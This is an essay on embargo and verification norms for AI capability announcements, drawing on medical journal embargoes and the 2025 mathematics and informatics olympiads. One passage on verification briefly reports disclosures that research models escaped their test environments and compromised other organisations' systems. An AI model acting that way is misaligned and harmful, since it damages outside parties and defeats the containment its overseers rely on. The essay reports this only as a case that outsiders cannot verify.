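# Embargo and verification norms for announcing frontier AI capability results

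## What a capability announcement is and why its terms are disputed

A capability announcement is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its systems has achieved a stated result. The result may be a score on a standard test or in a contest designed for people, a solution to an open problem, a scientific finding, or a weakness found in software. Developers make these statements in blog posts, papers, social media threads and calls with reporters, and mostly decide for themselves how thoroughly the result is checked first.

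Critics object to that freedom. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues wrote and the International Mathematical Union endorses, criticizes the release of results through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. It also objects that companies seek publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians have had a chance to examine the results. But a company that waits may see a rival announce first.

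### The kinds of result, and where the definition stops

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and companies often describe the scores in broader terms. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" for GPT-4 on graduate exams and Anthropic's claim that its model Claude reasons at graduate level. Companies also announce contest results, which are simpler to report. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20 in which seven of the 666 human entrants also got perfect scores (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026).

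The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859, is the obvious example of a solved open problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude on 20 November 2026. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An example of a security finding is Anthropic's announcement the same year that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software.

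Scientific findings are harder to define. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) argues that reports of language models deriving new science do not yet count as rigorous scientific claims, because nobody is in a position to disprove them.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 olympiad questions to four leading models and reported full marks for all of them. This was not a capability announcement, because Das was an outsider testing the models. Alpöge's statement is harder to classify because he posted it on his personal website. But he works for the company that makes Claude and discussed the timing with its leadership, so it seems right to count it.

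The test setup is the prompts, tools, time and computing budget used to run a model on a test. It can affect the score as much as the model does. After the 2025 olympiad, the testing project MathArena ran Google's public model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the problems. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and chose among them in a knockout tournament. This raised its scores significantly, but it still fell well short of a gold medal. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles then reported gold-medal performance from the same model, with more elaborate prompting and no further training. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that scores cited side by side are rarely comparable because the methods behind them differ.

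Priority is recognition as the first to obtain a result. In practice, it tends to go to whoever announces the result first, even if someone else obtained it earlier.

### Four things a norm can regulate

A norm about announcements can govern what evidence a developer must show, when it announces, who hears first, and how it words the claim. A developer can meet a norm on one of these and violate a norm on another, as a hypothetical case shows.

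Suppose a laboratory's model searches a library of old medicines and picks out one that kills a drug-resistant bacterium in a dish, and anyone who repeats the experiment gets the same result. The announcement can still be faulty in four ways, and fixing one does not fix the others. First, it can give too little evidence. If the laboratory publishes only a photograph and some praise, and leaves out the dose and the 3,000 other compounds the model proposed that did not work, readers cannot tell whether the model was skilled or lucky. Second, it can be badly timed. The laboratory might announce before its own chemists have repeated the test, in which case it was right by luck, or it might hold the finding back for eight months to launch it alongside a product, while hospitals go on using drugs that don't work. Third, it can reach the wrong people first, as when investors and a few friendly reporters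 get a call and doctors find out two days later from their patients. Fourth, it can overstate the finding. The headline "AI cures superbug" would be false, since killing bacteria in a dish is a long way from curing a person.

In 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The solutions were sound, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. The contest therefore had little chance of revealing a new ability. Epoch AI did see a gain in reliability, because each model had only one submission per problem and left no logical gaps. The term "gold medal" was accurate, but it suggested a much bigger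 advance than the results showed. Alpöge chose more cautious words for a much larger result, beginning his statement with "I believe I have". In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) remarked that day that the word "believe" mattered, though less than it would have a few years earlier.

OpenAI first presented its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, to reporters on a call (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), mainly addresses evidence and timing. AGMAI's members, nine mathematicians who advise AI companies unpaid, want significant results released "as soon as possible", together with the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and an account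 of comparable problems on which the model failed.

### Embargoes and what people confuse with them

An embargo is an agreement or request that people who already have a result not publish it until a date set by someone else. A request binds only those who choose to honour it, and the dispute over the 2025 olympiad began with a request.

In a publication delay, authors hold back their own work. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, had intended to wait another year before posting a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that set out to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. A colleague had been reading it for months. Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's release, and about eight hours later he added that several people, with the help of AI models, had reported problems in it. Torres (2026) recounts this in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked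 in Lean* and also quotes Alpöge's remark that the timing of his announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect". If Alpöge's employer imposed the constraint, that was also a delay. It would be an embargo only if people who already had the proof had agreed to keep quiet about it until a given day.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who must act on a finding before telling the public, with an agreed date for publication. It often includes an embargo, but its purpose is to give the maker of a faulty program time to fix it before attackers can read about the fault. An ordinary embargo only gives journalists time to write a better article.

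Staged release concerns access to the model. For example, Anthropic told the public what Claude Mythos Preview could do when most people could not use it. Under plain secrecy, the developer tells nobody and promises no date for disclosure.

Developers can mix these. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. It gave no details of the results, as AGMAI observed a week later. This is arguably worse than silence for anyone working on a proof, because they now know that the model may have solved their problem but cannot find out whether it has.

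### Who acts on an announcement, and what a bad one costs them

An announcement can be false, too early, or too late. It is too early if it comes before the checking is done or before the people it affects have had time to prepare, and too late if others have already made decisions that it would have changed. The harm from each of these differs from reader to reader.

| Who acts | If it is false | If it comes early | If it comes late |
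|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | They spend computing time chasing a result that does not exist | They feel pressure to answer with unchecked work | They duplicate a finished result |
| Investors | They put money into the wrong company | They trade on something nobody can yet assess | They know less than insiders do |
| Researchers choosing problems | They drop a question that is still open | They do the checking unpaid, and may lose credit for work nearly finished | They go on working on a solved problem |
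| Governments | They prepare for the wrong danger | They decide before experts have formed a view | They have less time to build defences |

The evidence for these drawbacks is uneven. It is fairly direct for governments, at least in showing that they react. *US to evaluate upcoming models* dates an American plan to evaluate models before release to roughly a month after the Mythos Preview announcement, which had caught the government's attention. Rival laboratories respond even to rumours. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as writing that rumours of other people's results had inspired its own attempt. A rumour that a problem has been solved gives a competitor evidence that current tools can solve it, so withholding the details protects a laboratory less than one might suppose.

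The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* gives the fullest statement of the harms to researchers. It protests an event at Caltech where participants would attack open problems with AI. Its signatories describe mathematicians who must verify, explain and sometimes discredit companies' results without pay or credit, and others whose careers suffer because they were proving the same theorems at the time. The letter is advocacy and does not measure how often either happens. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* adds a slower harm, that researchers may come to favour questions because machines can handle them rather than because the questions are deep. It also advises policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases. There is less evidence about investors. Salaudeen and colleagues write that benchmark claims increasingly influence investment, regulation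 and the use of models in critical systems, which makes the entries in the table plausible but does not show how large the effects are.

### When only the developer can run the model

Only the developer of an unreleased model can run it, so outsiders cannot repeat its results. This matters less if the model has produced something that people can examine without it, and a proof is the best case. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* gives the example of an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and verify in minutes.

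Independent verification is a check by people who neither work for the announcing laboratory nor depend on it for the outcome. Dozens of people independently verified the Riemann proof within a day by compiling the code, which they could do without Claude.

They verified the theorem, but a capability announcement is about the system. Torres, drawing on *Quanta Magazine*, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude with the mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which took a single prompt each. A valid Lean file looks the same in both cases. Judging the model requires knowing how much human help it had, what it cost to run and how many attempts failed, and the developer holds all of those records. Mossel says discovery claims are hard to test partly because transcripts of human help are missing, outsiders cannot search the training data for an earlier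 version of the "new" idea, and models change before anyone can repeat the work.

Outsiders can check contest marks only in part. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its olympiad answers to the organisers for grading, so outsiders could judge the answers, but graders cannot verify the company's claim that no human intervened from the scripts alone. A benchmark score gives outsiders even less to check, because it records how a model behaved in one test setup, and they cannot rerun the test without the model.

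None of this means that developers inflate their scores. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with scores from its own runs, and most of them agreed closely. But Epoch AI could make this comparison because it had access to the models, which were released between 2023 and 2025. The result is some reason to trust companies' scores in general, but a weaker reason to trust a striking score from a system that nobody else will be able to test for months.

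Giving outside testers early access helps, but only to a point. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that these testers often share a single connection with strict usage limits and cannot run large evaluations before release. They may form their own judgements, but they can examine only what the laboratory lets them see.

The hardest cases are those in which the result is an event inside the laboratory. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz argues that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. This slightly overstates the case on discovery, since Tech Policy Press reports that the AI company Hugging Face detected and contained one such intrusion five days before OpenAI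 connected it to its own testing. But Hugging Face could see only that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI had to supply the information that made the intrusion a finding about AI.

AGMAI asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. Its rules for release are a second-best option for companies that continue.

### Three aims that conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from three aims, each reasonable by itself: checking results first so that the public does not act on something false, informing people promptly so that they do not waste work or miss a danger, and not losing to a rival who does neither.

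The longer a result takes to check, the more checking it first conflicts with announcing it promptly. There was almost no conflict for the Riemann proof, because a day was enough to establish that it was correct, though understanding the argument will take far longer. When checking is slow, someone has to choose between the two. AGMAI wants companies to put their proofs into machine-checkable form as far as possible, but lets them publish without doing so where it would cause "unacceptable delays", provided they state clearly how much a computer has checked. The *Leiden Declaration* is more accepting of delay and tells mathematicians that preserving their values may be worth waiting longer for results.

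A laboratory can strike that balance alone, by labelling an unchecked result as unchecked or by paying for a faster check. It cannot secure priority, the third aim, on its own. Whether it loses priority during two weeks of checking depends on what its competitors do in that time, which it usually cannot see. A rule that requires waiting therefore has to apply to several laboratories at once, or give a laboratory that waits a way to prove afterwards that it was first.

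## How medical journal embargoes work

Medical journals persuaded competing newspapers to wait for one another long before AI laboratories faced the same problem. Each newspaper would like to be the first to report on a new drug, but they all hold the story until the same hour, and most of their reporters are content with this. The arrangement depends on two rules, one for authors and one for reporters, which people often mistake for a single rule.

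### The Ingelfinger rule and the press embargo

The Ingelfinger rule, which binds authors, dates from 1969, when Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM), wrote that authors should not send the journal material they had already "offered to any book, journal or newspaper". Oransky (2015) writes in *How Publish or Perish Promotes Inaccuracy in Science—and Journalism* that Ingelfinger worried about researchers sharing data with the press before peer review, in which other experts scrutinize a paper. But the condition he set was exclusivity, and a journal has its own reasons to want to print an important result first. *The Ingelfinger rule* (Relman, 1981), by a later editor of the journal, describes a policy meant to discourage reports from appearing in medical newspapers and the popular media before NEJM published them.

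Under a press embargo, a journal sends reporters a paper early, and in return they promise to hold their stories until a set time. *More on the Ingelfinger rule* (Relman, 1988) distinguishes the embargo, which is an agreement with the media about timing, from the Ingelfinger rule, which is an understanding with authors. The embargo is older. Oransky traces it to scientific institutions in the 1920s, and by mid-century the editor of the Journal of the American Medical Association was letting an Associated Press reporter read page proofs at the association's headquarters.

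An author who breaks the Ingelfinger rule may lose the publication, while a reporter who breaks an embargo may lose early access to later papers. The two rules support each other. If authors talked freely while a paper was under review, reporters would have the story before any embargo began and would have little use for an advance copy.

Most complaints about "embargoes" are about the Ingelfinger rule for authors. Mark Henderson, then science editor of the *Times*, made this point at a 2009 debate described in National Geographic's *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* He considered the rule a much bigger problem than embargoes because it frightens scientists out of discussing their work before any embargo exists. Journals have explained that an ordinary conference talk doesn't break the rule, provided the speaker isn't seeking publicity, but scientists are still afraid.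 Oransky has heard many stories of scientists who presented findings at a meeting and then begged reporters not to write about them. Some of these findings had immediate implications for public health.

### From acceptance to the hour of release

A press embargo covers only the last part of the publication process. NEJM receives more than 4,500 research papers a year and publishes about 5% of them. According to NEJM's *Publication Process*, two outside reviewers usually report within one to two weeks, the editors discuss the paper at a weekly meeting, and a statistician examines most of the papers still under consideration. The authors then revise the paper, and only the editor-in-chief can accept it. The journal gave its authors the following schedule in 2016.

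1. Manuscript editors work on the accepted text, and the authors correct two sets of proofs.
2. Four weeks before publication, the journal tells the authors the date and the embargo schedule, and asks whom reporters should contact.
3. One week before publication, reporters who have agreed to the terms receive the paper and the contact details. The authors' universities may send out press releases of their own under the same embargo.
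4. Reporters interview the authors and other experts, and write their stories without publishing them.
5. At 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday the journal puts the issue online, and the stories come out.

The *Science* journals allow only four days of advance contact with reporters, according to EurekAlert! (2018), a service that distributes research press releases. EurekAlert! accepts material up to two weeks ahead. When it asked its registered reporters in 2017 how much notice was reasonable, most chose five days. Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media* describes the weekly timetable that the fixed hours produce: the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on Monday, the American Medical Association's journal on Tuesday, *Nature* and NEJM on Wednesday, and *Science* on Thursday.

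### What the wait is supposed to achieve

Defenders of the system say that peer review catches errors, that doctors need to have the paper when patients ask about it, and that equal access lets reporters work carefully. All three claims are plausible, but they support different rules.

Findings reported before peer review often remain unpublished. *Characteristics of Medical Research News Reported on Front Pages of Newspapers* found that 57% of the front-page medical stories in its sample reported mature research, while 24% reported preliminary findings that were still unpublished three years later. *Media reporting on research presented at scientific meetings* found that a quarter of the conference presentations that drew press attention never reached the medical literature. An unpublished finding isn't necessarily wrong, but readers have no full account of it to examine. Journals' rules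 also failed to keep these findings out of the news.

Peer review has finished before reporters get the paper, which is a difficulty for defenders of the embargo. In the *PLoS Biology* editorial *Science in the News*, Parthasarathy (2006) concedes that weeks or even months can pass between acceptance and release, which makes the moment when science becomes news "somewhat arbitrary". Vincent Kiernan, a journalist whose book *Embargoed Science* (2006) is the fullest attack on the system, would therefore drop the embargo and keep the review. In an essay for the American Physical Society, he proposes that scientists should be free to talk as soon as a journal accepts their paper, and that the journal could put the accepted text online for its subscribers at once. Editors can reply that they use the weeks after acceptance to correct the text, which is a fair reason to wait until it is ready but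 doesn't justify showing the finished text to reporters a week before anyone else.

The Conversation's *The logic of journal embargoes* argues that news stories about a paper during peer review could put pressure on the process, and that many journals would then reject the paper. The concern about pressure seems reasonable, but the warning about rejection is circular, because journals reject such papers only if they have chosen to have an Ingelfinger rule.

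The argument that embargoes prepare doctors for patients' questions was stronger when journals travelled by post, because patients could read about a new treatment before their doctor's copy arrived. Even then, Edward Huth, who edited *Annals of Internal Medicine*, doubted that embargoes still made sense, because researchers had already presented most important findings at meetings attended by the press. NEJM's schedule also serves this purpose badly, since reporters have had the paper for a week by the time subscribing doctors get it on Wednesday evening. The embargo does ensure that a full, reviewed paper is available when the first story appears. PLOS's *Embargo Policy* gives this as its justification, which is stronger for PLOS than for most publishers because anyone can read its papers free of charge.

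Under an embargo, Kiernan told WNYC Studios' *Embargoed Science*, reporters know they won't get the story first or last, so they can spend the time finding experts and checking the work. He doubts they need the extra time, since reporters cover Supreme Court decisions and tax bills, which are no simpler than a drug trial, without advance copies. In his APS essay he quotes Peter Wrobel of *Nature*, who admits that most stories don't take even three days to write. Kiernan also thinks reporters with a week are likely to make the same mistakes as reporters with a day, partly because they will spend much of the week on other stories.

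Access is also less equal than the argument requires. In 2024 NEJM planned to restrict which publications could get early copies, but dropped the plan after health journalists protested, according to their American association (AHCJ, 2024). Some sources go further and use what journalists call a close-hold embargo, which limits whom a reporter may consult before publication. Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016) describes complaints that the US Food and Drug Administration had done this. A close-hold embargo still delays publication but removes the main benefit of the delay, because a reporter who can't show the work to an outside expert has only the source's account to rely on.

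### What studies of news quality can settle

The most useful evidence concerns press releases. For *Influence of medical journal press releases on the quality of associated newspaper coverage*, Schwartz and her colleagues (2012) collected 100 research articles from five major medical journals, working backwards from January 2009, and graded 68 press releases and 343 newspaper stories about them. Newspaper stories were substantially more likely to give the basic facts of a study, quantify its results and state its limitations when the press release did. Poor releases may have been worse than none, according to Medical Xpress' *Quality medical journal news releases can help newspapers do a better job* (2012).

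This was an observational study, so good releases may have accompanied papers that were easier to report well. But other work is consistent with its findings. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* found that releases and news stories tended to stress the benefits of experimental treatments, probably because the conclusions in the papers' abstracts did too. An embargo that gives reporters several days with a paper may therefore not help them much if the paper itself is slanted.

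Kiernan's larger objection is that embargoes supply reporters with ready-made "eureka moments" several times a week, drawing them away from fraud, failed research and the slow accumulation of evidence. *Media Coverage, Journal Press Releases and Editorials Associated with Randomized and Observational Studies* (Wang, Bolland and colleagues, 2015) offers some indirect support. It compared media coverage of two kinds of study published in the seven leading medical journals in the first three months of 2013: randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, and observational studies, which are usually weaker evidence about whether a treatment works. The amount of coverage did not differ, so reporters were evidently not singling out the strongest research.

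None of these studies made the comparison a direct test would need, between papers under embargo and similar papers released without notice. It therefore remains unproven that embargoes improve accuracy or that they cause shallow reporting. When Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre pressed Kiernan on this at the 2009 debate, he conceded that the "real problem is not the embargo" but competition and editors' demands for timely stories. In an essay quoted by NASW (2016), the US association of science writers, Oransky makes the related point that embargoes would lose much of their power if journalists stopped believing they had to publish the minute a study came out.

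### The aspirin trial and Reuters, 1988

The best-known broken embargo concerned a trial in which some 22,000 American doctors took either aspirin or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, on 18 December 1987, because the doctors on aspirin were having fewer heart attacks. NEJM scheduled the report for its issue of 28 January. Reporters at the time received each issue on Monday and held their stories until 6 p.m. on Wednesday, according to Time's *A Journal's Headache*.

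Reuters sent out the story on Tuesday 26 January, about 36 hours early according to the Los Angeles Times article *Reuters Challenges Medical Periodical’s Rules on News Stories*. Newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, then saw no point in waiting and published it too. Relman stopped Reuters' early airmail copies for six months. Desmond Maberley, an executive editor at Reuters, replied that the agency had not broken the embargo, because a business reporter in Washington had learned of the result independently and had not known of the embargo. He added that Reuters would now get the journal elsewhere and publish when it liked, because it no longer had an agreement to keep.

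Herbert Scheinberg, a physician and one of the trial's subjects, was angry about the wait rather than the leak. He said people with heart disease could have started taking aspirin six weeks sooner, and accused the researchers of keeping quiet at the journal's request so the journal could have its front-page story. Relman called this "simply nonsense" and said other experts had to scrutinise the findings first.

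Forty days passed between the end of the trial and the planned release. Analysis, review and printing took the first 38, while the authors stayed silent, and the press embargo took the last two. Relman's answer is a good one for the weeks of review, but it doesn't address the final two days, when the review was over and newsrooms across the country had the paper. Scheinberg complained mostly about the authors' silence, which no reporter had agreed to.

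### Urgent findings and preprints

Journals do make exceptions. Bioethics Today's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule* describes one for research on urgent public health matters, which authors may release before publication. NEJM also offers rapid review for such papers. It usually answers requests within three business days and makes a first decision within about two weeks, but doesn't promise faster publication after that. BMJ's *Publication embargo* lets authors give unpublished work to a government body or public inquiry if they notify the journal and make sure the recipients know of the embargo. Officials can then act on a finding before it becomes public, much as software makers can fix a security flaw that researchers report to them privately.

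An exception only helps if someone invokes it, and both authors and editors have reasons to wait. After a 2009 mumps outbreak in Orthodox Jewish communities in and around New York, health officials gave some children a third dose of vaccine. David Schultz of NPR later wanted to report whether the extra dose had worked or caused side effects, but the journal *Pediatrics* had embargoed the results, according to SEJ's *When News Embargoes May Endanger Public Health* (2012).

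Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, have changed the rule for authors more than any exception has. Physicists and mathematicians had posted preprints for decades, and they became much more common in medicine during the Covid-19 pandemic. By the end of 2020, NEJM was accepting papers already posted on a nonprofit preprint server if the authors disclosed the preprint. The Publication Plan's *How to preprint properly* (2022) reports that by February 2022 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had added a section on preprints to its recommendations, covering the choice of server and how to cite preprints.

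The penalty has softened too. Under Ingelfinger's original rule, an author who publicised work too soon could lose the chance to publish it in the journal. BMJ asks authors whether they have posted a preprint or publicised the work, and warns that after extensive coverage it may not issue a press release, so they may lose only some publicity. Press embargoes have survived this change, and in 2024 most medical journals still sent papers to reporters a few days before publication. But if a preprint exists, the embargo covers only the reviewed version, because the finding is already public.

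### The four conditions, and whether AI laboratories meet them

An embargo holds when both sides need the same gatekeeper, the parties expect to deal with each other again, everyone knows the hour of release, and somebody can punish a breach without undue difficulty. It does not need a journal. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA teams, which run gravitational-wave detectors, offered "trusted journalists" an embargo before releasing a catalogue of detections. It ran from Thursday evening to the early hours of Monday. *Communicating the gravitational-wave discoveries of the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA Collaboration* (2024) says that a longer period, or a better choice of day, might have served reporters better. An AI laboratory could already offer reporters a similar embargo, but the conditions for making the laboratory itself wait are mostly missing.

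Reporters need NEJM for stories, and researchers need it for their careers. Oransky writes that publishing in peer-reviewed journals is about the only thing that counts with grant reviewers and promotion committees. This is why a journal can silence authors for months. An AI laboratory can reach customers and investors through its own website, where no outside publisher can reject its post, so nobody can easily impose an embargo on it. The laboratory can impose one on reporters because it controls their access, especially when it alone can run the model. EurekAlert! provides a small check, since it normally accepts only embargo times set by journals or the organisers of meetings and press events, and warns that reporters may see "arbitrary" embargoes as hype. But a laboratory can avoid this check by emailing reporters directly.

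NEJM comes out every week, so a reporter who breaks an embargo can lose advance access to the next issue. Reporters who cover AI also return to the same few companies, and probably have as much reason to keep their word. People who might ask an AI company to delay an announcement have less leverage because they deal with it less often. The organisers of an olympiad meet its entrants once a year, and a mathematician whose problem a model has just solved may never deal with the company again.

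The journal's fixed release time, Wednesday at 5 p.m., works partly because the journal has no stake in which newspaper benefits most. An AI laboratory sets its own release time and can move it earlier if it hears that a rival is close. An embargo also binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson noted in 2009 that reporters who get a story by another route are free to run it, and Reuters relied on the same defence in 1988. Such independent access is unusual in journalism but normal among AI laboratories, because a competitor that has solved the same problem has its own result and has not agreed to wait. Even an agreement that covered every laboratory would have to set the release date before any of them knew which was ahead.

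Journals can penalize embargo breaches with little effort and vary the severity. Vence reports in *Why I Warned AAAS About the Hack* that when the German journalist Philipp Hummel accidentally published an embargoed story in 2016, EurekAlert!'s owner told him it would monitor his activity for a while. PLOS removes offenders from its press list for a period that it decides. These penalties come too late to save the embargo that was broken. After the *Guardian* ran a story on mantis shrimp larvae early, the journal lifted its embargo for everyone. This is one of many such cases in *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*, a post on Oransky's blog Embargo Watch. A penalty can still deter the next breach if the offender has no other way to get the papers, which is why Relman tried to make sure that Reuters had none.

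An AI laboratory already has its own results, so nobody can punish it for announcing early by withholding them. Newspapers could refuse to cover a company that announced too early, but each would fear that its competitors would run the story. The nearest equivalent to Relman's suspension is probably for a contest's organisers to refuse to grade a laboratory's answers the following year, which would hurt only a laboratory that still wanted the grade.

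## Requests to hold back AI olympiad results

In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asked AI companies not to announce their results until some time after the closing ceremony. The request resembled a journal's embargo, but the organisers had far less power to enforce it than a journal editor would. OpenAI announced its result on the evening of the ceremony.

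### July 2025, day by day

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, so gold was the obvious next target, and only one company could announce it first.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, says that about two months before the contest, the IMO emailed the company about entering a version with answers written in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Brown says the IMO never offered an ordinary-language option. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* quotes both this account and one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's model answered in ordinary language and, according to Hassabis, received an official grade. Neither Brown nor Hassabis explains why Google had an option that Brown says OpenAI was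 never offered.

Google DeepMind announced nothing on Friday 18 July. Hassabis later said this was out of respect for the IMO Board's "original request", which suggests that the company already had something to announce.

On Saturday 19 July, the students received their medals at a ceremony on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at about 6 p.m. local time. Some early posts online put the announcement before the end of the ceremony. Brown says it came afterwards. A volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems, sragavan99 (2025), agrees in *IMO 2025*, but puts the gap at less than an hour.

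**Monday 21 July.** Google DeepMind announced the same score, 35 out of 42. Hassabis said the company now had permission to share it.

Harmonic, another AI company with a result from the contest, had planned to announce it on Monday 28 July. The organisers had requested that date, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*.

The accounts of the request itself don't agree.

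| Who gives the account | How long companies were to wait | Who asked them |
|---|---|---|
| Brown, OpenAI | Until after the closing ceremony | One member of the IMO board |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Until experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim | The IMO Board, addressing all AI labs |
| Graders | At least a week after the closing ceremony | The IMO |
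| Press report | Until 28 July | The organisers |

These accounts could all be honest. Willison's impression is that Google took part officially and OpenAI did not. Perhaps the full request went only to companies that had entered, and OpenAI heard a shorter version in conversation. But Hassabis describes a request to every lab. Brown says that "at no point" did anyone ask OpenAI to wait longer. Even so, OpenAI knew from that conversation that the timing mattered to the IMO, and it could have asked whether other companies had been given a later date.

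Google also announced early, a week before 28 July. If Hassabis is right that Google had permission, the board either dropped the date after OpenAI's announcement or had never held to it firmly.

### Attention for the students and time for grading

Hassabis's version of the request contains two reasons for waiting, and they call for different waits.

If the aim is to keep attention on the students, the wait should depend on how long newspapers stay interested in the contest, not on whether the answers have been marked. A week is a reasonable guess. The wait should be the same for every company, including those that don't want an official grade, because a headline about an ungraded model takes just as much attention from the students.

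If the aim of waiting is accurate grading, a company should be able to announce its results once its marks are final. Grading might take two days for a clean set of proofs and several weeks for a messy one, so companies could finish at different times. A company outside the official process would have no grade to wait for, but it would still have a duty to check its own work.

OpenAI's announcement therefore looks worse by the first standard than by the second. Google had its grade, so its announcement looks fine by the second standard, but it was also early by the first. Google waited two days, which was kinder to the students than one hour but well short of a week. The grader sragavan99 complained that the students deserved the sole limelight "for much longer than one hour" and that competing companies had since rushed to announce their own results.

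The same grader thought the press would probably have written about the students if it had not been writing about AI. This is plausible for some of the coverage, but nobody has measured it, and a newspaper without an AI story may not write about the olympiad at all. There are also reasons for waiting that don't depend on press coverage. The students and their teachers were still celebrating when the news arrived, and OpenAI would have lost little from a short delay except the chance to be first.

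### How the answers got their marks

OpenAI gave its model's answers to three former IMO medallists, who marked each answer separately and then had to agree on the score. The medallists were well qualified, but OpenAI had chosen them, so their marking was not independent verification.

Official marking differs from marking by former medallists mainly in how it treats imperfect answers. The IMO's graders, called coordinators, work from confidential mark schemes. They hear from the leaders of the national teams and consult other coordinators and the person in charge of the problem, so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap. Former medallists can tell whether a proof works, but without the scheme they can only estimate how many points to deduct for a gap.

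Who marks a complete proof hardly matters, because any competent marker would give it seven points. But both companies scored 35, the lowest score that earned gold in 2025, so one lost point would have reduced either result to silver. Both posted their solutions, which held up when other mathematicians looked for gaps, so OpenAI's medallists seem to have marked correctly. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI announced a gold-medal result before anyone outside its control had confirmed it.

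Google's claim to an official grade may also be disputed. Hassabis said that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the result. sragavan99 called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that consulting a couple of graders is very different from using a channel that everyone in charge of the problems and marking has endorsed. The remark didn't name a company, so it may not refer to Google.

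Even an undisputed grade would have applied only to the written answers. Google had trained its model on additional problem-solving and theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about IMO problems in its instructions. OpenAI said that it had not optimised its model for the IMO. Neither model used tools or the internet. The two companies reached the same score, and a coordinator reading the scripts would have had no reason to mark either one higher because of these differences.

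The graders also had practical complaints. They were volunteers who had come to mark students' work. At the dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of an AI company other than OpenAI approached them with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. sragavan99 thought OpenAI's announcement had prompted this, which seems likely, since a company that had just lost the chance to be first would want its marks quickly. A grader at the dinner would have no team leader to consult and no colleagues to compare marks with, so the marks would lack most of the checks that keep official marking consistent.

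No formal agreement governed how the companies took part, and nobody had said what an official IMO certificate would involve. This also let a company withhold a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes a student's mark even if it is zero. To prevent this, sragavan99 wanted future tests to follow public conditions set by somebody outside the AI companies.

### The informatics olympiad writes down its terms

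The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, met in Bolivia a week later. Its committee had heard about the IMO. In the minutes published by IOI (2025), Ben Burton, a former president of the contest, warned of the "immense backlash" there, and the committee drafted terms for AI companies while the event was under way:

- IOI had to approve every announcement in advance, but should not refuse unreasonably.
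- Companies could publish from 19:30 Bolivian time on 9 August, one week after the start of the closing ceremony. The time was the same for all of them.
- An announcement should not mention any other AI company.
- A company that competed on site could say that IOI staff had verified the absence of meaningful human help. A company that competed online had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this.
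- IOI asked all of them to disclose any human interaction with their systems, in as much detail as possible.

The committee said the week would avoid distracting from the contestants and leave time to agree on the wording. The second reason differs from the IMO's concern with grading, because an online entrant might have an accurate score and still give readers the impression that somebody had watched the run.

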